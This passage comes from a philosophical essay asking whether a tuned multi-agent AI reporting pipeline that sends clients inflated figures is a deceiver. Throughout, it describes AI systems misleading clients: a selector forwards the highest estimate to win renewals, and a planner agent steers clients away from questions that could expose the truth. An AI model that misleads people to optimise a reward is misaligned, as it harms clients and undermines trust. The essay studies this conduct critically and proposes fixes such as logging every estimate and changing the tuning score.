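- It has internal states that stand for how the world is, and these serve as its beliefs.
- It has other internal states that set its goals.
- It can use those beliefs to act on its surroundings and pursue those goals.

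List thinks that firms and states meet these conditions, because economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents. Pedestrians on a street don't meet the conditions, and neither do workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents.

The best argument for treating the pipeline as an agent is that this predicts its behavior well. Over many rounds of tuning, its reports will follow whatever keeps clients paying. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns this idea into a formal test. A group is a collective agent if a simpler model, with one rational agent in place of the group, correctly predicts what the group does, even after someone intervenes on the group.

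Their main example is a common reinforcement learning design with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic tries only to predict the reward for each action, and the actor tries only to get high predictions from the critic. Neither tries to get the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a single-decision version, the pair behaves like one agent that does. The pipeline has a similar structure, since the selector forwards whichever estimate scores highest and the tuning adjusts the scores to fit the renewals.

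In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on pollution levels. Treating each country as one agent predicted the results with 95 percent less error than assuming that pollution would never change under one voting rule, and with 89 percent less error when the median vote won. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the error was 9 percent higher. So whether a group resembles an agent can depend on how its members' contributions are combined, and in the pipeline the selector does this.

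But another of their results counts against the pipeline being an agent. If each member of a group follows a fixed rule, even if the other members' rules change, and the simpler model keeps every distinction in the information the group acts on, then the group is not an agent in any interesting sense. "Interesting" here means that the agent's policy would be different in some other circumstances. Without that requirement anything would count as an agent, since even a stone behaves exactly like an agent that doesn't care what happens.

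The pipeline is in this position whenever the company isn't tuning it. So, as with Ward and colleagues' test, the pipeline could count as an agent only together with its tuning.

Even this larger system doesn't clearly meet List's conditions. He treats successful prediction as evidence of agency, but an agent must actually have the beliefs and goals. The count of renewals in the tuning code might pass for a goal, but nothing in the system seems to be its belief about the product. The ten estimates disagree, the selector uses them only to find the highest, and no part would detect a contradiction between one month's report and the previous month's.

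Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that accounts like List's, which look for real internal representations, should also require some unity of purpose. The pipeline has little unity, because the analysts try to be accurate and the selector undoes their work. This can't be decisive, since people are often at odds with themselves and still count as agents. The pipeline's lack of any belief about the benefit is a bigger problem for calling it a deceiver. A system that aims for renewals and has no view about what is true may mislead people constantly, but it is not a deceiver in the traditional sense.

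### A team that plans and remembers

Now suppose the company replaces the pipeline with a team of agents that share a notebook. One agent averages the ten estimates and enters 6 percent as the team's best figure. Another notes that the client has read 12 percent and seems to believe it. A planner, whose goal is to keep the client, reads the notebook before each report and changes its approach after every cancellation. When the client asks a question that might expose the old figure, the planner tells the writer to talk about next year.

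This team meets List's conditions much more clearly. The notebook contains a view about the product and another about the client, the plan contains a goal, and the team acts on all of them. An investigator could confirm this by writing in the notebook that the client has just seen an independent audit. If the next report becomes accurate, that entry works as a belief about the client. The team also seems to meet Thormann's definition of strategic deception, because it has one state representing that the claim is false, another for the goal of getting the client to believe it, and a third for how to do so.

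In this version the planner is probably the deceiver, and the other agents are its tools. But the company could divide the work further, so that one agent compares the figures and only marks certain topics as sensitive, while another steers the report away from those topics without learning why. The team as a whole would then hold and act on a full set of beliefs and aims that no single agent had. There would still be a deceiver, the team, even though none of its agents was one.

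Critics of group agency object that members vote strategically to control what their group decides, so we should explain the outcome in terms of the members rather than the group. This objection may apply to a team whose agents know about each other, but it doesn't apply to the analysts in the pipeline, who don't know a selector exists.

Real teams of language models may fall anywhere between these examples. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) distinguishes integrated teams from loose collections of agents. It reports that teams became more stable and better aligned on shared goals when the researchers got the agents to consider each other's thinking, but that establishing when such integration arises will take more work.

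The pipeline is a clear case of deception without a deceiver partly because it is so crude. A company that wanted a better product would probably add memory, planning and some way to learn from complaints, which could supply the missing beliefs and goals. More capable systems may therefore be less clear cases, though they needn't be deceivers. For example, if the notebook gave 12 percent as the team's best figure, the team would be sincere but wrong.

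### The people who run the system

The pipeline example assumes that nobody at the company has noticed the problem. Now suppose the sales director discovers that the reports run high and that clients renew because of this. She could have the selector forward the average of the ten estimates, but she leaves the selector unchanged. She says she only wants the renewals and is sorry about the false beliefs.

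By Ward and colleagues' test for intention, she intends clients to believe the inflated figure as a means to the renewals. If they were going to believe it whichever selector she used, the honest selector would serve her just as well, so their believing it is part of her reason for keeping the tuned one.

An engineer who makes the same discovery might leave the selector alone because replacing it would delay another project. She would do the same even if the clients never read the reports, so she foresees that they will be misled but does not intend it. That difference might not matter much to a client who found out.

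Whether an informed person intends clients to be misled or only foresees it can depend on why the system works. If clients renew because of the false figures, anyone who knows this and keeps the system for the renewals intends the clients to be misled. If clients renew because the reports are pleasant to read, someone who keeps the system for the renewals only foresees that the figures will mislead them. So once people know how the system works, their intentions can depend on whether misleading clients is its function or a by-product.

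A third employee, the finance manager, suspects that the figures are too good and decides not to ask for the other nine estimates. Lawyers call this willful blindness. He doesn't know or believe that the reports are false, so the traditional definition doesn't cover him. Carson's looser version requires only that he not believe the figure himself, so it covers him if he wants clients to believe it. He is like Michael, who vouched for a bridge he knew nothing about. But an employee who has never wondered about the figures believes the reports and is as misled as the clients.

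The case becomes ordinary human deception by means of a machine when someone who could stop or correct the reports no longer believes them but keeps sending them so that clients will believe them. This is true even if she never planned it and the software has not changed. The shopkeeper is in the same position once he tests the scale, finds that it reads heavy, and puts it back on the counter.

Before that point, people can still be responsible when a system misleads. List holds people responsible for what an AI system does only to the extent that they knowingly operated, authorized or designed it, and he includes a duty of diligence before anyone uses it. Whoever chose renewals as the score had a design role. Experiments have shown that training a model on people's approval can make it better at getting wrong answers accepted, so that person had some reason to check the reports against the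 facts. List also doubts that unpredictability alone excuses a system's makers.

Knowledge can also be spread through a company so that nobody has enough of it. The data team may know that there are ten estimates, and the marketing team may know that high figures sell. List discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed appropriate. List argues that companies themselves can be responsible if, among other conditions, they can make moral judgments and have the relevant information or reasonable access to it.

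The pipeline's owner has that access, because all ten estimates are on its server. The owner may well be responsible for misleading its clients, but that doesn't make it a deceiver, just as the ferry company's responsibility doesn't mean that it intended to sink a ship.

### What selection wants

The remaining candidate for the deceiver is the process that tuned the pipeline. We naturally say that the tuning "wanted" renewals and "discovered" that exaggeration brings them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends this way of talking. He calls anything an intentional system if we can predict its behavior well and extensively by treating it as having beliefs and goals, and he finds it useful to talk about natural selection in the same terms.

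But Dennett's view doesn't supply a hidden deceiver. *Nature's Mind* (2005), a blog post, discusses ants that carry dead nestmates out of the nest. This keeps the nest clean, but the ants only react to a chemical and have no concept of death or hygiene. The post quotes Dennett on who recognized that the behavior was a good idea: "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody." Selection favored the behavior for a reason, but nothing represented that reason.

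Peter Godfrey-Smith calls such thinking a trap. He grants that it can be useful, but says that people who start talking about little agents with agendas find it hard to stop. Dennett complained that Godfrey-Smith's book gave no examples of anyone misled by such thinking. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, sides with Godfrey-Smith and tries to supply the missing examples.

According to Wilson's review, Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* argues that treating an evolved organism as an agent is often justified, because its traits may all serve one goal, but that treating selection itself as an agent often leads to confusion. In the pipeline, we should likewise be more suspicious of claims that the tuning wants something than of claims that the reports have a purpose.

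von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, has a more specific objection. He agrees with Dennett that purely physical descriptions miss real patterns in natural selection, but argues that the notion of Mother Nature's beliefs does no work, because she simply does what she "desires". Compare someone who wants tea and goes to an empty cupboard. We need her false belief to explain the trip. Tuning that only counts renewals never makes that kind of trip, since it keeps whatever won. A deceiver in the traditional sense needs a view of what is true, and this is exactly what we can leave out when we describe the tuning.

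That changes if the company lets a language model do the tuning. The model might read the renewal figures, form a theory of why clients stay, and rewrite the writer's instructions to fit. Because the theory could be wrong, we would need to cite the theory itself, and not just the real reasons clients stay, to explain what the model did. Such a tuner could be a deceiver of a familiar kind, even if the agents it instructs are not.

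According to *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* (Harnad, 2009), Jerry Fodor held that Darwin was wrong to compare nature with animal breeders, because only minds can select. The company's tuning is closer to breeding, since a person chose the score. But she chose renewals and never considered whether the reports were true. Someone who accepts Fodor's premise would have to say that the overstatement was an unselected by-product, however many reruns showed that it won the renewals.

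Dennett's view also creates a problem for anyone who wants functions to be plain facts, as Ruth Millikan points out in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021). Dennett interprets natural design by treating nature as if it had a mind, so he must always allow some freedom in saying what a trait is for. On his view, a rerun with clients who can check the figures would support the claim that the selector's function is to mislead, but another reading might remain possible.

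### The firefly's answer

A functionalist can reply to all of this that the firefly case has no hidden intender either, yet we still say that the male was deceived. The predator's flash misleads him, and predators flash as they do because it misled earlier males, so his mistake is no accident.

The functionalist can also admit that there is a deceiver, if the word only means the sender of such a signal. In that sense the firefly and the pipeline are both deceivers, though no one means to deceive in either case. Much of the disagreement is then about whether the word "deceiver" implies an intention to deceive, and no experiment on the pipeline will settle that.

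How we describe the case still has practical consequences. First, it affects whom we can question. If the sales director is the deceiver, a client can show her the nine discarded estimates and demand an explanation. Pettit calls such agents "conversable" because we can challenge them with reasons and get reasons back. List thinks a well-organized company can be conversable too, for instance through its ethics committee.

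The pipeline isn't conversable. If the client asks the writer agent why the figure is so high, the agent can only report the figure it received. The team with the notebook could give a fuller answer, but misleading the client serves the team's goal, so an investigator would do better to read the notebook. List mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka to fit robots and other autonomous systems with an "ethical black box", which would record their internal states as a flight recorder does. For the pipeline, a log that shows all ten estimates beside the published one would be enough.

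The description also affects which fix will work. Replacing the selector won't stop a director who wants clients to believe inflated figures, because she can have the writer inflate them instead. The planner in the team may also find another way to keep the client, so the company would have to change the planner's goal. The pipeline has no agent that would work around the repair, so a selector that forwards the average would end the exaggeration with the next report. But if the company keeps tuning for renewals, the exaggeration will probably return without anyone wanting it, so the company also has to change the score it tunes for.

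The law could give it a reason to do so. List suggests that strict liability, as in the food industry, may be appropriate where an AI system can't be responsible for its own actions. Owners would then pay for the harm their systems do even if nobody was at fault. A company couldn't avoid liability by not checking what its product had really earned each client, and it would want to find out before the client did.
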